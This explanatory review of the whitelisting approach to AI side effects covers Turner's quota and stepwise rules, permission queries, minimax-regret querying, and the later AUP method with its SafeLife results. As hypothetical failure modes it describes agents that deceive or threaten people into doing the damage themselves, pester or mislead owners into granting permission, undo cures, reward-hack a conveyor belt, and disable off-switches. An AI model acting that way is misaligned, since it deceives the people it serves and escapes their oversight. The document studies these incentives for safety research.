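
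### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The natural fix is to penalize only the changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. TurnTrout suggested using a quota for this. The program predicts how often each unlisted transition would occur without the agent, and the penalty starts only when the actual count exceeds the prediction. If the owner was going to eat 8 pieces of sushi, the quota for sushi → eaten is 8, so the robot has no reason to take the plate.

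A quota counts changes by kind, not by object, which creates a loophole. Suppose the owner would have broken one glass while washing up, so the quota for glass → shards is 1. If the robot does the washing-up and keeps that glass safe, it can break one other glass anywhere in the house without penalty. Turner said that an agent with a quota would do no worse than if it had taken no action, but that this could still be undesirable.

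The quota also fails when people respond to what the robot does. Suppose the robot finishes the laundry and the owner bakes a cake instead of spending the hour folding shirts. Baking involves 5 unlisted changes, none of which would have happened without the robot, so the robot loses 35 points. It would score higher by hiding the flour to prevent the baking. Turner said in the discussion that people want to be free to act in response to the agent, not only to do what they would have done in its absence.

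### Letting people react

Two weeks after the original post, Turner published an attempt to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's. He modeled this as a game in which the agent and the other people each make a choice every turn. He assumed that the agent could identify the other agents around it and perfectly predict their choices and the consequences of its own.

One version compares reality with a simulation in which the robot does nothing and the owner acts as if the laundry were done. The owner therefore bakes a cake in both, the two sets of changes cancel out, and the robot is not penalized.

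This works only if the agent's actions don't affect what other people are able to do. In Turner's example, the agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. In the comparison, where the vase never moved, the person tries to break it but can't. Because the vase breaks only when the agent has moved it, the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

### Comparing at every step

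In Turner's final version, the agent simulates two futures for each step t of its plan. In the first, it carries out the first t steps and then does nothing. In the second, it stops one step earlier. Any unlisted change that appears only in the first future is a result of step t.

The owner's decisions cancel out if the simulated owner behaves the same way in both futures, responding to the earlier steps but not yet to step t. When the robot pushes the vase, the owner leaves it alone in both futures. One step later, both futures start with the vase already moved and the owner breaks it in each, so the robot receives no penalty.

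This rule can still penalize the agent for damage that never happens. Turner's example is an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it:

| Step | If the agent stops before it | If the agent takes it and then stops | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Vase intact | Vase breaks | 7 |
| Catch | Vase breaks | Vase intact | 0 |

The agent loses 7 points although the vase is fine. Turner therefore added the condition that a change counts only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when the agent carries out its whole plan. In symbols, the changes that count against step t are

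(Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁) ∩ E

where Eₜ is the set of unlisted changes that follow if the agent stops after step t, and E is the set that follows from the complete plan. The caught vase never breaks, so its breakage isn't in E and the penalty is zero.

The agent can also be penalized for damage that would have happened anyway. Turner imagined an asteroid about to hit the Earth. An agent that causes similar destruction avoids the penalty only if it does the same thing to the same objects at the same time. In the house, suppose the cat is going to knock over a vase at noon. A robot that breaks the vase at eleven gets no penalty under a quota, as long as no other vase breaks, but it gets the full 7-point penalty under the step-by-step rule.

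The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan, not with the number of people. With two simulated futures per step, a 200-step plan needs 400 simulations. A bigger practical change is that the penalty for one step now depends on the rest of the plan, because nobody can tell whether the push did any damage until the agent has caught the vase or missed it.

The rule also relies on the agent finishing what it started. If somebody switches the robot off between the push and the catch, the vase breaks. By September 2018, Turner thought an impact measure should penalize plans that would do great damage if someone disabled the agent partway through.

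### Getting other people to do the damage

Turner thought the step-by-step rule solved clinginess, but he saw that it created the opposite problem, which he later called scapegoating. If other people's choices never count against the agent, it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage. For instance, a robot whose way is blocked by a vase could tell the owner that the vase is cracked and dangerous. The owner smashes it and throws it away, and the robot goes through without a penalty. A more capable agent could use threats.

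He concluded that an agent that must answer for people's reactions has a reason to restrict them, as when the robot hides the flour, while an agent that doesn't have to answer for them has a reason to exploit them. He didn't regard this trade-off as a fault in his formulas, and suspected that impact measures lie on a continuum between the two extremes.

Turner's example of a forest fire suggests why it is hard to pick a point in between. Someone can light the fire, talk another person into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends with another person lighting it. People usually feel less responsible in the last case because they couldn't have known what would happen, but an agent that can predict everything would have known. Turner asked how a rule that doesn't rely on human values could distinguish forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which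 the person happens to break it. He had no answer, and became slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise one.

He wondered whether a solution might use something like the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The method adds the participants one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what they contributed. The pushed vase breaks only if the robot moves it and the owner hits it, so whoever comes second contributes the whole breakage. Each gets half, so the robot would lose 3.5 points instead of 7 or nothing. That would weaken both bad incentives without removing either.

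It is also unclear who should count as "other people". A commenter suggested extending the rule to anything in the environment that can react to the agent. Suppose the robot throws a ball and a dog knocks over a vase while chasing it. Treating the dog as making its own choices would let the robot use it to clear away vases, but holding the robot responsible for what the dog does would give the robot a reason to shut it in the yard.

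The same commenter thought combining the step-by-step comparison with the comparison against complete inaction might avoid the trade-off, but didn't say how. Turner argued for the trade-off from examples and did not prove it, so a better rule may exist.

### Damage that comes later

The commenter then raised a different objection, about an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it breaks a few steps later. If each comparison covers only the next moment, the vase is already on the belt in both futures by the time it breaks, so the agent is not penalized for the break. The whitelist could prevent this by leaving out "vase near belt → vase on belt", but only if whoever compiled it took into account that this belt breaks vases. In a vase factory, where the belt carries vases to the next stage of production, the same change should be on the list. The commenter thought that supplying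 accurate causal information for every task was "a big ask".

Turner agreed that the post as written had this problem, and explained that he meant the simulations to run indefinitely. The simulated vase eventually breaks if the agent stops after putting it on the belt, but not if the agent stops one step earlier. The breakage therefore counts once, against the step that put the vase there. This removes the need to include the belt in the whitelist, but the agent then has to predict what the belt will do. Turner accepted that such prediction would be difficult for long, chaotic chains of events, but he had wanted to see where a solution would lead if he ignored practical limits.

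Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem and use a similar remedy, which they call inaction rollouts. They simulate doing nothing from the actual state and from the baseline state, and compare the two at every later moment. An earlier version by Turner and colleagues compared them at only one later moment, so it missed anything that happened after that.

Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives each step γ times the weight of the step before, so a lasting difference that begins k steps after the action counts for γᵏ of its full value. If γ is 0.99, a vase that breaks after 2 steps counts for 98%, after 100 steps for 37%, and after 500 steps for less than 1%. An agent could still reduce its penalty by choosing damage that happens later.

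Demski's point about vases that fall over after the agent has finished was one half of a dilemma. The other half is that if the penalty does cover long-term effects, the agent might try to hold everything still, or to make the world look as much as possible as if it had never done its task. Turner's step-by-step rule avoids part of this problem because it covers the long-term effects of the agent's own steps but not other people's decisions. It is less clear that the rule removes the incentive to undo the task.

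### Undoing good work

Turner blamed clinginess for the case where an agent cures people and then cancels out the benefit. Suppose sick people die if the agent does nothing, and sick → healthy is on the whitelist. The agent then incurs no penalty for the cure itself, but each cured patient goes on to break things.

If a patient lives another 40 years and makes 10 unlisted changes a year, the agent loses 2,800 points under the original rule. It would lose only 7 by killing the patient, since a death moves one object from one class to another, as breaking a vase does. It would lose none by choosing stasis, which is presumably why Turner expected it to do so.

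Under the step-by-step rule, anything the patient later breaks is the patient's own doing, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Turner therefore seems mostly right. But the agent still answers for consequences of the cure that nobody chooses, such as the patient's eventual death from old age, decades after they would have died untreated. The agent loses 7 points for that death unless the whitelist contains death from old age, and it could still save those points by freezing the patient.

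Whitelisting does better with the vase on the conveyor belt, where an agent earns a reward for rescuing the vase and may then put it back. A quota penalizes extra breakages but not prevented ones, so the agent gains nothing by returning the vase. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this reasoning. Their agents stopped putting the vase back when the penalty counted only options the agent had lost for good, because taking the vase off the belt then incurred no penalty for them to offset.

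Some offsetting is desirable, however. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent should close the door, even though doing so offsets an effect of its own earlier action.

An agent that uses the ordinary stepwise comparison with rollouts leaves the door open. When it opens the door, it loses 7 points because the vase will break if it does nothing more. Closing the door doesn't recover those points, because the broken vase is now the default outcome, and it uses up a step. The 2020 paper recommends comparing from the start of the job instead, when the door was closed, because this gives the agent a reason to close it again.

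Turner's rule also handles the door case correctly, because of the condition he added for the caught vase. If the robot closes the door, the vase never breaks and the robot loses no points for having opened the door. If it leaves the door open, it loses 7 points, so closing the door is worth the 1-point penalty.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes the wider choice between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to offset. Comparing the current state with the start of the job catches the open door, but it also brings back the incentive to return the vase to the belt. The 2020 paper relies on the task reward to deal with that problem. If the agent earns a point for every moment the vase is intact, instead of a one-time reward for rescuing it, it loses points by putting the vase back.

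In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that the first version of the conveyor-belt test had a worse problem with its reward. The agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again, collecting the reward each time. The researchers fixed this by making it impossible to catch the vase a second time.

The host, Daniel Filan, doubted that better rewards would be enough for something like a cure for cancer, since the designer would have to specify all the good things that people do with the extra years. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and didn't have a good answer. One idea was to reset the baseline once the agent has finished its task, so that the new baseline includes the cured patients, but Krakovna called this a bit hacky.

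### What counts as doing nothing

The 2020 paper also turned the sushi test into a definition of an incentive to interfere. An agent has this incentive if, when the task reward is removed and only the impact measure counts, some policy scores better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. Turner's original whitelist creates this incentive. With no laundry to fold and no penalty for steps, a robot loses 7 points if it does nothing and its owner eats the sushi, but none if it takes the plate away.

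Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure that passes, at least where nothing happens by chance. The agent gets extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, such as putting flowers in the vase, but only if they would have remained achievable by default. In the sushi test, the agent took the dish every time without this restriction and never with it. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the restriction reduced the average number of interferences per attempt from 0.64 to 0.05.

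Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will walk in and knock over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop that person, and it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. Averaging the possible outcomes gives a baseline with a tenth of a broken vase, which matches neither outcome. The method should instead compare the result with what would have happened this time without the agent. A simulator can replay the same random events, but the researchers didn't see how to do this in the real world.

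The real world also has no obvious "do nothing" action. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent judged against that baseline is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Turner raised a similar problem on a larger scale. If an advanced AI did nothing, its makers would probably conclude that the design had failed and build another, so the baseline would include whatever the second AI did.

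More recent papers have not settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise comparison, so that an agent isn't penalized repeatedly for one action and gets no penalty when it does nothing. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. In medicine, the reference action could be the usual treatment instead of no treatment.

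*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose baseline is an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. Kosoy's baseline is for judging performance, not measuring side effects, but it might suit the winding road example. A human driver wouldn't crash, so the agent would answer for the spilled coffee.

Whoever chooses the baseline may have an interest in the result. If a robot's maker could choose after an accident, it could pick a version of "doing nothing" in which the vase breaks anyway. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of agents' actions, fixes the do-nothing action in a contract so that the operator can't change it after seeing the price. The contract also lists what counts, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions.

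*RLVP* (2026), a paper on training agents with penalties that a program can verify, recommends the simpler rule of penalizing what an agent does and never what it fails to do. Under this rule, the laundry robot would not be penalized for letting its owner eat. But an agent can avoid the penalty by getting someone else to make the change. If it emails a colleague asking them to delete some files, the log records the deletion under the colleague's name.

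## Finding and correcting a list that is too strict or too permissive

Even when the penalty covers only the robot's own changes, the whitelist may be too strict because it omits a harmless change, or too permissive because it includes a harmful one. A list learned from a few recordings will probably have both faults, since the recordings leave out many harmless changes and may include an accident.

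### What each error looks like

A robot whose list is too strict may leave a job undone or do it in an odd way. Suppose it can wipe a table with a cloth in 12 steps or pick up the crumbs by hand in 17, but dry cloth → wet cloth isn't on its list. (The household figures in this section are all invented.) If an unlisted change loses it 7 points, as before, it picks up the crumbs by hand.

A detour may be correct, as when the robot goes round the vase, so it doesn't prove that the list is wrong. To check, the designer can run the same robot in simulation without a penalty and see which unlisted changes its faster plan causes. A person can then judge whether the robot was right to avoid them.

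A strict list can also leave people worse off without their noticing. Turner warned that whitelisting could get us stuck in a "tolerable yet sub-optimal future". If a robot gardener's trusted data include no examples of rose pruning, it will leave the roses unpruned. They survive, and the owner has no pruned garden to compare them with. Turner accepted some loss of this kind because he meant the whitelist to rule out some good outcomes along with, he hoped, many more bad ones.

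A list that is too permissive is harder to detect than one that is too strict, because the robot finishes on time and its penalty is zero. Comparing this with a run without the penalty doesn't reveal the error, since the robot does the same damage in both runs. The designer may learn of the error only when somebody finds the damage.

### An audit

A designer can estimate how often the whitelist forbids harmless changes and allows harmful ones by having people who haven't seen it label a sample of changes as harmless or harmful. The trusted data are a poor source for this sample because they should contain almost no harmful changes. A better source is a simulated robot with no penalty, like the ordinary agent that broke over 80 objects in Turner's experiment.

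Suppose the labelers look at 200 changes and call 160 harmless and 40 harmful. The designer then checks each against the list, and finds 40 harmless changes missing from it and 6 harmful ones on it. Changing the classes moves both numbers:

| Classes | Harmless changes off the list | Harmful changes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 of 160 (25%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| All plants merged | 24 of 160 (15%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
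| Paper split into three kinds | 48 of 160 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Vegetables merged, paper split | 36 of 160 (22.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

The original list has carrot → carrot slices but nothing for parsnips or leeks. If the designer merges all plants into one class, the robot can slice those without penalty, but it can also slice the orchid. Splitting paper into newspapers, letters and documents makes the list stricter. The robot now loses points for burning letters, but it also loses points for shredding junk mail, because the recordings show people shredding only newspapers.

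The last row is better than the original on both counts. The designer finds this improvement by reading the individual cases, since the totals don't show which classes to merge. Conflicting labels for the same entry are one useful sign. If paper → ash appears ten times in the sample, labeled harmless six times and harmful four times, the class "paper" is too broad.

The percentages are rough. With only 40 harmful changes in the sample, finding 6 on the list is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 29%. Counting errors also treats a burned passport the same as a burned postcard, so the designer should look at the worst errors too.

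### The same change in two places

The labelers need to see where each change happens, because a whitelist entry applies everywhere. If they approve paper → ash after seeing someone light a fireplace, the whitelist also allows the agent to burn the records in an archive.

Splitting the class by kind of paper helps if the classifier can tell the kinds apart. Often it can't, because they look the same. For example, a receipt for shoes is waste paper unless its owner wants to return them, and it looks the same either way.

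The designer could instead split the class by location and list only "paper in fireplace → ash". But Turner's robot may move objects freely, so it could carry a document from the archive to the fireplace and burn it there without penalty. To prevent this, the designer would have to treat moves as transitions too, and the list would grow quickly. Splitting twenty entries across six rooms already produces up to 120, not counting moves between rooms.

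A commenter on Turner's post suggested putting machine-readable tags on common objects to tell the agent what they are for. Turner thought that more advanced agents probably wouldn't need the tags if they could recognize objects reliably. The commenter replied that people need such labels too. For instance, some patients wear medical tags because paramedics could otherwise kill them by accident. The commenter seems right about the archive, where a valuable document may look like scrap. It would be safer to tag the paper that the robot may burn than the paper it must keep, because a forgotten tag would then only leave some scrap unburned.

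### When a missing entry does harm

Turner claims that an incomplete whitelist makes an agent miss opportunities but doesn't make it less safe. This is true for the table and the roses, where doing nothing is safe, but doing nothing isn't always safe.

Suppose a pan catches fire while the owner is cooking. None of the recorded examples included a fire, so full extinguisher → empty extinguisher isn't on the list, and the robot loses 7 points for using the extinguisher. Under Turner's original rule, it would also lose 7 points for every cupboard that burned, so it would still have a reason to put the fire out. Under his later step-by-step rule, it isn't penalized for damage from a fire its owner started, so it loses points only if it uses the extinguisher. The later rule stops the robot from interfering with people's lunch, but it also removes the robot's reason to put out the fire, unless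 the task reward supplies one.

A missing entry can also lead the robot to make a harmful change that is on the list. Suppose the robot has to light a stove, and its list contains paper → ash but not kindling → ash. It would lose 7 points for burning kindling and none for burning the mail, so it burns the mail. Adding kindling → ash would remove this incentive, although the robot could still burn the mail if that were quicker.

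Gaps in the list can also weaken the protection of everything else, because the designer may have to lower λ to get the robot to do any work. Turner's claim therefore holds when the list has no harmful entries, λ is fixed, and the robot can safely stand still.

### Asking for permission

Turner suggested that the agent could help extend the list. It would learn to predict the value of each action and the transitions the action would cause. If one unlisted transition was blocking many otherwise rewarding plans, the agent could ask a person to allow it.

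Suppose the robot wipes six tables a week. Permission to wet the cloth would save it 5 steps each time, or 30 points a week. It also walks past the vase 20 times a week, and breaking the vase would save 2 points per trip, or 40 points a week. A robot that asked first about the change that would save the most points would ask to break the vase. Ranking changes this way helps find the entries that matter, but a person still has to judge whether they are harmless.

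Sometimes no single entry is worth asking about. If a loaf of bread is worth 10 points and needs three unlisted changes, approving one still leaves a penalty of 14 for the other two, so the robot won't bake. It has to ask about at least two together.

Turner wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person giving it. A robot that would gain 30 points a week from a yes might ask while its owner is on the phone, keep asking after each refusal, or describe breaking the vase as clearing the hallway.

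Making the robot indifferent to the owner's answer is tricky. Giving it 30 points for a refusal would make the two answers equally good, but then it would gain 30 points just by asking. A designer might do better to train the robot as if its list will never change, so that its estimates take no account of approval. A separate program could read those estimates, find the blocked plans and write the question, and the designer could retrain the robot if the owner agreed. This would stop working if the robot kept learning through many rounds of questions, because it could discover which behavior tends to precede a longer list.

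Turner expected people to approve some bad entries however careful they were, so he wanted the agent to notice when an outcome might not be what they had intended, and to check first. This is a lot to expect of an agent that was given a whitelist partly because its goals might be wrong.

An owner may approve a bad entry because they are thinking of a single case. For example, an owner who lets the robot burn today's newspaper may not realize that the entry covers all paper everywhere. The approval question should therefore name the whole class and show some of the more valuable things in it.

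Such questions correct only a list that is too strict. The robot has nothing to gain by reporting that paper → ash is too broad, so people have to find such entries through audits and delete them. They also have to look for chains, because deleting paper → ash achieves little if paper → shreds and shreds → ash are still on the list.

### Choosing what to ask

People will tolerate only a limited number of questions, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh work out which ones the agent should ask in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). Their list contains features of the surroundings instead of transitions, such as the cleanliness of one carpet or the position of one box. The agent knows it may change the free features and must leave the locked ones alone. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until somebody tells it otherwise.

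This is an absolute ban, with no penalty weight. The planner chooses x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent will take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. It maximizes the total reward, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), under the condition that

x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

A further condition keeps the numbers consistent with how the world responds to each action. Any plan that meets both conditions will never change a feature without permission, however large the reward for doing so. The guarantee assumes the agent has a complete and correct model of what its actions do.

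In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of some rooms. Here is a simplified version, with invented step counts:

| Route | Features it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Over the clean carpet | Carpet | 5 |
| Through the door, moving a box | Door, box | 7 |
| Through the door, round the boxes | Door | 10 |
| The long way | None | 13 |

The robot may interrupt its owner once, to ask about a fixed number of features. It chooses its question by the minimax-regret rule. For each possible question, it works out how many more steps a different question of the same size could have saved in the worst case, and it asks the question for which that number is smallest.

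Suppose the robot can ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed the door, so the robot takes 13 steps instead of 10. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed the carpet, so the robot takes 13 steps instead of 5. Asking about the box has the same worst case as asking about the door, and permission to move the box is useless without the door. The robot therefore asks about the carpet. If it can ask about two features, it also asks about the door.

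Checking every question takes too long when there are many features. The method first discards features that no optimal plan would change, such as a box that isn't in the way, and then skips questions that can't beat one it has already checked. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 6 × 6 grids with 10 randomly placed carpets, in 1,500 trials. The method matched an exhaustive search over the relevant features, and the exhaustive search became much slower as the questions got longer. A simpler method built its question in steps, each time adding the features that one promising plan would change. It did well on short questions but fell behind on longer ones. When the robot could ask about nearly all the carpets, even random questions were good.

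A designer can use a cruder search in a larger house without making the robot less safe, because any plan the robot carries out must still satisfy the ban. The cruder search may produce poor questions that waste the owner's time.

The 2018 method needs at least one safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has none. The robot asks the person about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person. To choose its questions well, it needs an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free to change.

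In one of their examples, there are two routes to the switch. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 50% chance of being free to change, and features 2 and 3 each have a 60% chance. A robot that starts with the route most likely to be safe, and asks first about the feature on that route most likely to be free, needs 2.24 questions on average. A robot that asks about feature 1 first needs 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

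The simpler rule scores a question by how much progress it is likely to make toward finding a safe plan or showing that none exists. A yes counts for more if it removes many of the obstacles to a safe plan, and a no counts for more if it rules out many plans. A second rule estimates how many questions would remain after each answer. In 6 × 6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and the two rules were much faster.

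Turner had compared the 2018 method with his own and objected to the work of listing every feature. He also objected that it needs a complete model of the environment, while his needs a reasonably accurate one only for predicting what would have happened without the agent. He thought that the 2018 method didn't handle chance, and that an agent using it, unlike his own, "would do literally anything to prevent unknown effects".

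The 2020 paper partly answers the last two points. Its robot gives up and reports when it finds no safe plan. Where actions have uncertain results, the designer can limit how often the robot is expected to enter forbidden states instead of banning them outright. But both methods assume that only the robot changes the world, as the 2020 paper acknowledges. If a cat changes a locked feature, the ban would rule out every plan that continues from there.

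A clear advantage of features over transitions is that they allow more specific permissions. Each carpet is a separate feature, so permission to dirty the one in the hall doesn't extend to the one in the study. Permission can also depend on other features, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of an owner who lets the robot leave inside doors open as long as the outside doors stay shut. A whitelist can't express this unless the designer builds it into the classes. But a list of features is much longer, and with conditions like these the number of cases to plan for can approach the number of possible states of the whole house.

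### Making money and winning wars

All of these corrections assume that the job needs a manageable number of changes. Orders like "make money" or "win this war" require too many, and they led one commenter to doubt the long-term value of avoiding side effects. An AI told to make money may exploit certain quirks of the stock market but mustn't hack a bank. An AI told to win a war has to protect civilians, but if it values their lives too highly, the enemy can win by using human shields.

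For a whitelist, this is the problem of the fireplace and the archive on a much larger scale. Money moves from a customer's account to a company's in both an honest sale and a fraud. To put the two in separate classes, a designer has to define honesty and consent, which means writing much of the detailed model of human values that the commenter thought the AI would need anyway.

Turner wanted a second safeguard in case the AI's values were wrong. He also argued that large side effects tend to accompany extreme ways of pursuing a goal, so an agent that must balance its goal against a cautious impact measure can do only limited harm. He conceded that whitelisting was not yet a satisfactory measure of this kind.

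Another participant suggested giving the AI narrower goals. People would choose one variable in its model of the world and ask the AI to bring it to a certain value at a certain time. The AI should let the consequences of that change happen but cause few other effects. For "make money", it would list the other effects, such as a product sold and customers with less cash, score them, and check for later consequences that the list didn't explain. The participant thought "win this war" would be very hard to define and preferred specific military objectives.

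A skeptic asked how the score could allow the sale of useful gadgets but rule out gadgets that catch fire, Ponzi schemes and the sale of weapon designs to terrorists, unless it amounted to a full account of what people value. The participant answered that the score could be cautious instead of complete. It might identify a range of outcomes that isn't dangerous, or keep the AI from deciding certain matters either way. But the participant admitted that most of the difficulty remained in translating the AI's model of the world into terms people understand.

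The objection looks very strong against using a whitelist as the main safeguard for orders this broad. It is much weaker against using one for a laundry robot, whose owner could label most of the relevant changes in an afternoon. Turner later made a similar distinction. Interviewed on AXRP (2021), he separated the practical aim of a robot that doesn't break things from the more ambitious hope that an advanced AI could do something useful without changing the world too much. He said he was no longer as excited about the second.

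## Why the proposal was hardly built

Turner worked on whitelisting for only a few months. The links under TurnTrout's original post give the dates of the posts that followed it:

| Date | What Turner posted |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2018 | The whitelisting proposal |
| 30 June 2018 | An attempt to cure clinginess, which led to scapegoating |
| 2 September 2018 | A list of requirements for any impact measure |
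| 18 September 2018 | A new measure, based on goals instead of objects |
| 1 October 2019 | An argument against measuring impact by changes in the world's state |

The grid-world experiment in the first post appears to be the only implementation. A brief search of research papers found no later implementation, only other ways of avoiding side effects. Even Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did not mention whitelisting when they reviewed earlier work in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

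### Turner's change of mind

The trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating discouraged Turner. In his 18 September post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he recalled worrying that he had put himself out of work, because the trade-off seemed like strong evidence that no simple idea lay behind "impact". He then decided that the problem was thinking about effects on the world at all.

His list of requirements from two weeks earlier already suggested this. He wanted a measure that gives roughly the same score however the agent describes the world. His example of a measure that fails this requirement was change in object identities, as with the floor that becomes tiles.

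In the September post, Turner wrote that "Impact isn't about object identities." He started from the intuition that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then dropped "bad" and defined impact in general as any change in that ability. On this view, breaking a vase matters because its owner can no longer put flowers in it.

In October 2019, he asked readers to spend three minutes looking for cases where the object rule and their intuitions disagree. His own list included losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test, having your heart broken and losing your sight. Lost keys are still keys and a person locked in a room is still a person, so a whitelist penalizes neither change. He also gave an example of the opposite error. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.

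In another thought experiment, Turner predicted that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to someone who had no idea what anything is made of. If so, people's sense of impact doesn't depend on how they divide the world into objects, whereas a whitelist depends entirely on that division.

These examples show convincingly what people mean by impact, but they are weaker reasons not to build a whitelist. A laundry robot that breaks nothing is useful even if it sometimes loses the keys. A designer could also add a class such as "keys out of reach", though this partly concedes Turner's point, because the class describes what somebody can do with the keys. But by September 2018 Turner wanted a measure that would be safe in an arbitrarily powerful agent, and a rule that missed imprisonment did not meet that standard.

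### Attainable utility preservation

Turner called his new method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent its task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing for one step. The average difference is the penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

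Here n is the number of auxiliary goals, Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from that point if it pursued goal i, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

As an invented example, suppose the robot with the box has two auxiliary goals: filling the vase with flowers, currently worth 10 points to it, and reaching the window, worth 8. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 8, so the average change is 5. With λ set to 1, the robot would lose 5 points by breaking the vase and save only 2 by taking the shorter route, so it goes around the vase, provided the detour barely changes either value.

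The agent is also penalized for becoming better able to achieve its auxiliary goals. If it picked up a tool that raised the second value from 8 to 12, the average change would be 2. Turner included gains because an agent with a badly chosen goal could do great harm by first acquiring resources or power. In his example, making one paperclip hardly affects what else the agent can do, but turning the planet into paperclips affects it greatly. Penalizing gains also discourages an agent from disabling its off-switch when it expects to be shut down, because staying on would let it pursue goals it otherwise couldn't. A whitelist would discourage this only if the designer had separate classes for working and disabled switches.

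AUP needs no list of objects, so nobody has to tell the agent about vases. But it isn't obvious why preserving the agent's ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about. Turner said in a 2021 interview on AXRP that he had no formal answer when he wrote the first AUP paper. His informal answer was that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For instance, an agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve most of them better.

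One critic of the 2018 proposal expected it to block most interesting plans, both useful and catastrophic. The critic thought that adjusting it to allow the useful plans would also allow the catastrophic ones.

### The SafeLife test

The 2020 paper tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier test worlds. The agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked places or removing red ones, but not for sparing the green cells, which are easy to destroy. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

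The agent had only one auxiliary goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent the next million steps learning to estimate how well it could do this, and then trained on its task with the penalty, usually for another 3.9 million steps. Turner and colleagues compared it with the same kind of learner without a penalty:

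| Task | Reward | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Build gray cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

Surprisingly, a single goal chosen without reference to green cells still protected them. The agent did less damage in every task and earned less reward in only one. But the researchers tested the agents in the worlds where they had trained, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different worlds. In separate runs, the agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

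They also tested an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state. It did less damage than AUP in two of the three tasks where nothing appeared at random. When cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward.

The paper includes no whitelisting agent, so its results don't show that AUP works better than the method it replaced. SafeLife already distinguishes cells by color, so a designer could have whitelisted empty → gray and red → empty and left out every change to green cells. The agent would also have needed a way to ignore patterns that change by themselves.

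Other researchers were also moving away from object-based definitions of side effects. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their approach reduced the complex problem of defining side effects to the simpler one of defining possible future tasks. In 2026, Overman and Bayati adapted AUP's penalty for language-model agents.

By 2021, Turner had lost much of his hope that impact measures would make very advanced AI safe. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined such an AI with a knob that sets how much impact it may have. If nobody knows how far the knob can safely be turned, competing firms will each decide for themselves, and he expected somebody to turn it too far. The penalty weight λ is such a knob, so the argument applies equally to whitelisting.

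Another reason was that impact measures don't address the possibility that training produces a system with goals its designers didn't specify. He had also come to doubt that the AI people should want is best described as maximizing an objective, since he thought almost all objectives would lead to catastrophe.

After finishing his doctorate in 2022, Turner called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence, though he still thought the SafeLife result was cool. He wished he had stopped working on impact measures much earlier. Another researcher who had worked on them had also moved on, and replied that they weren't very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion.

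Whitelisting lost its only known developer within about three months, and a few years later the people most likely to revive it were leaving the subject. This is probably the main reason nobody ran further experiments.

### Whether a safeguard must work for very capable agents

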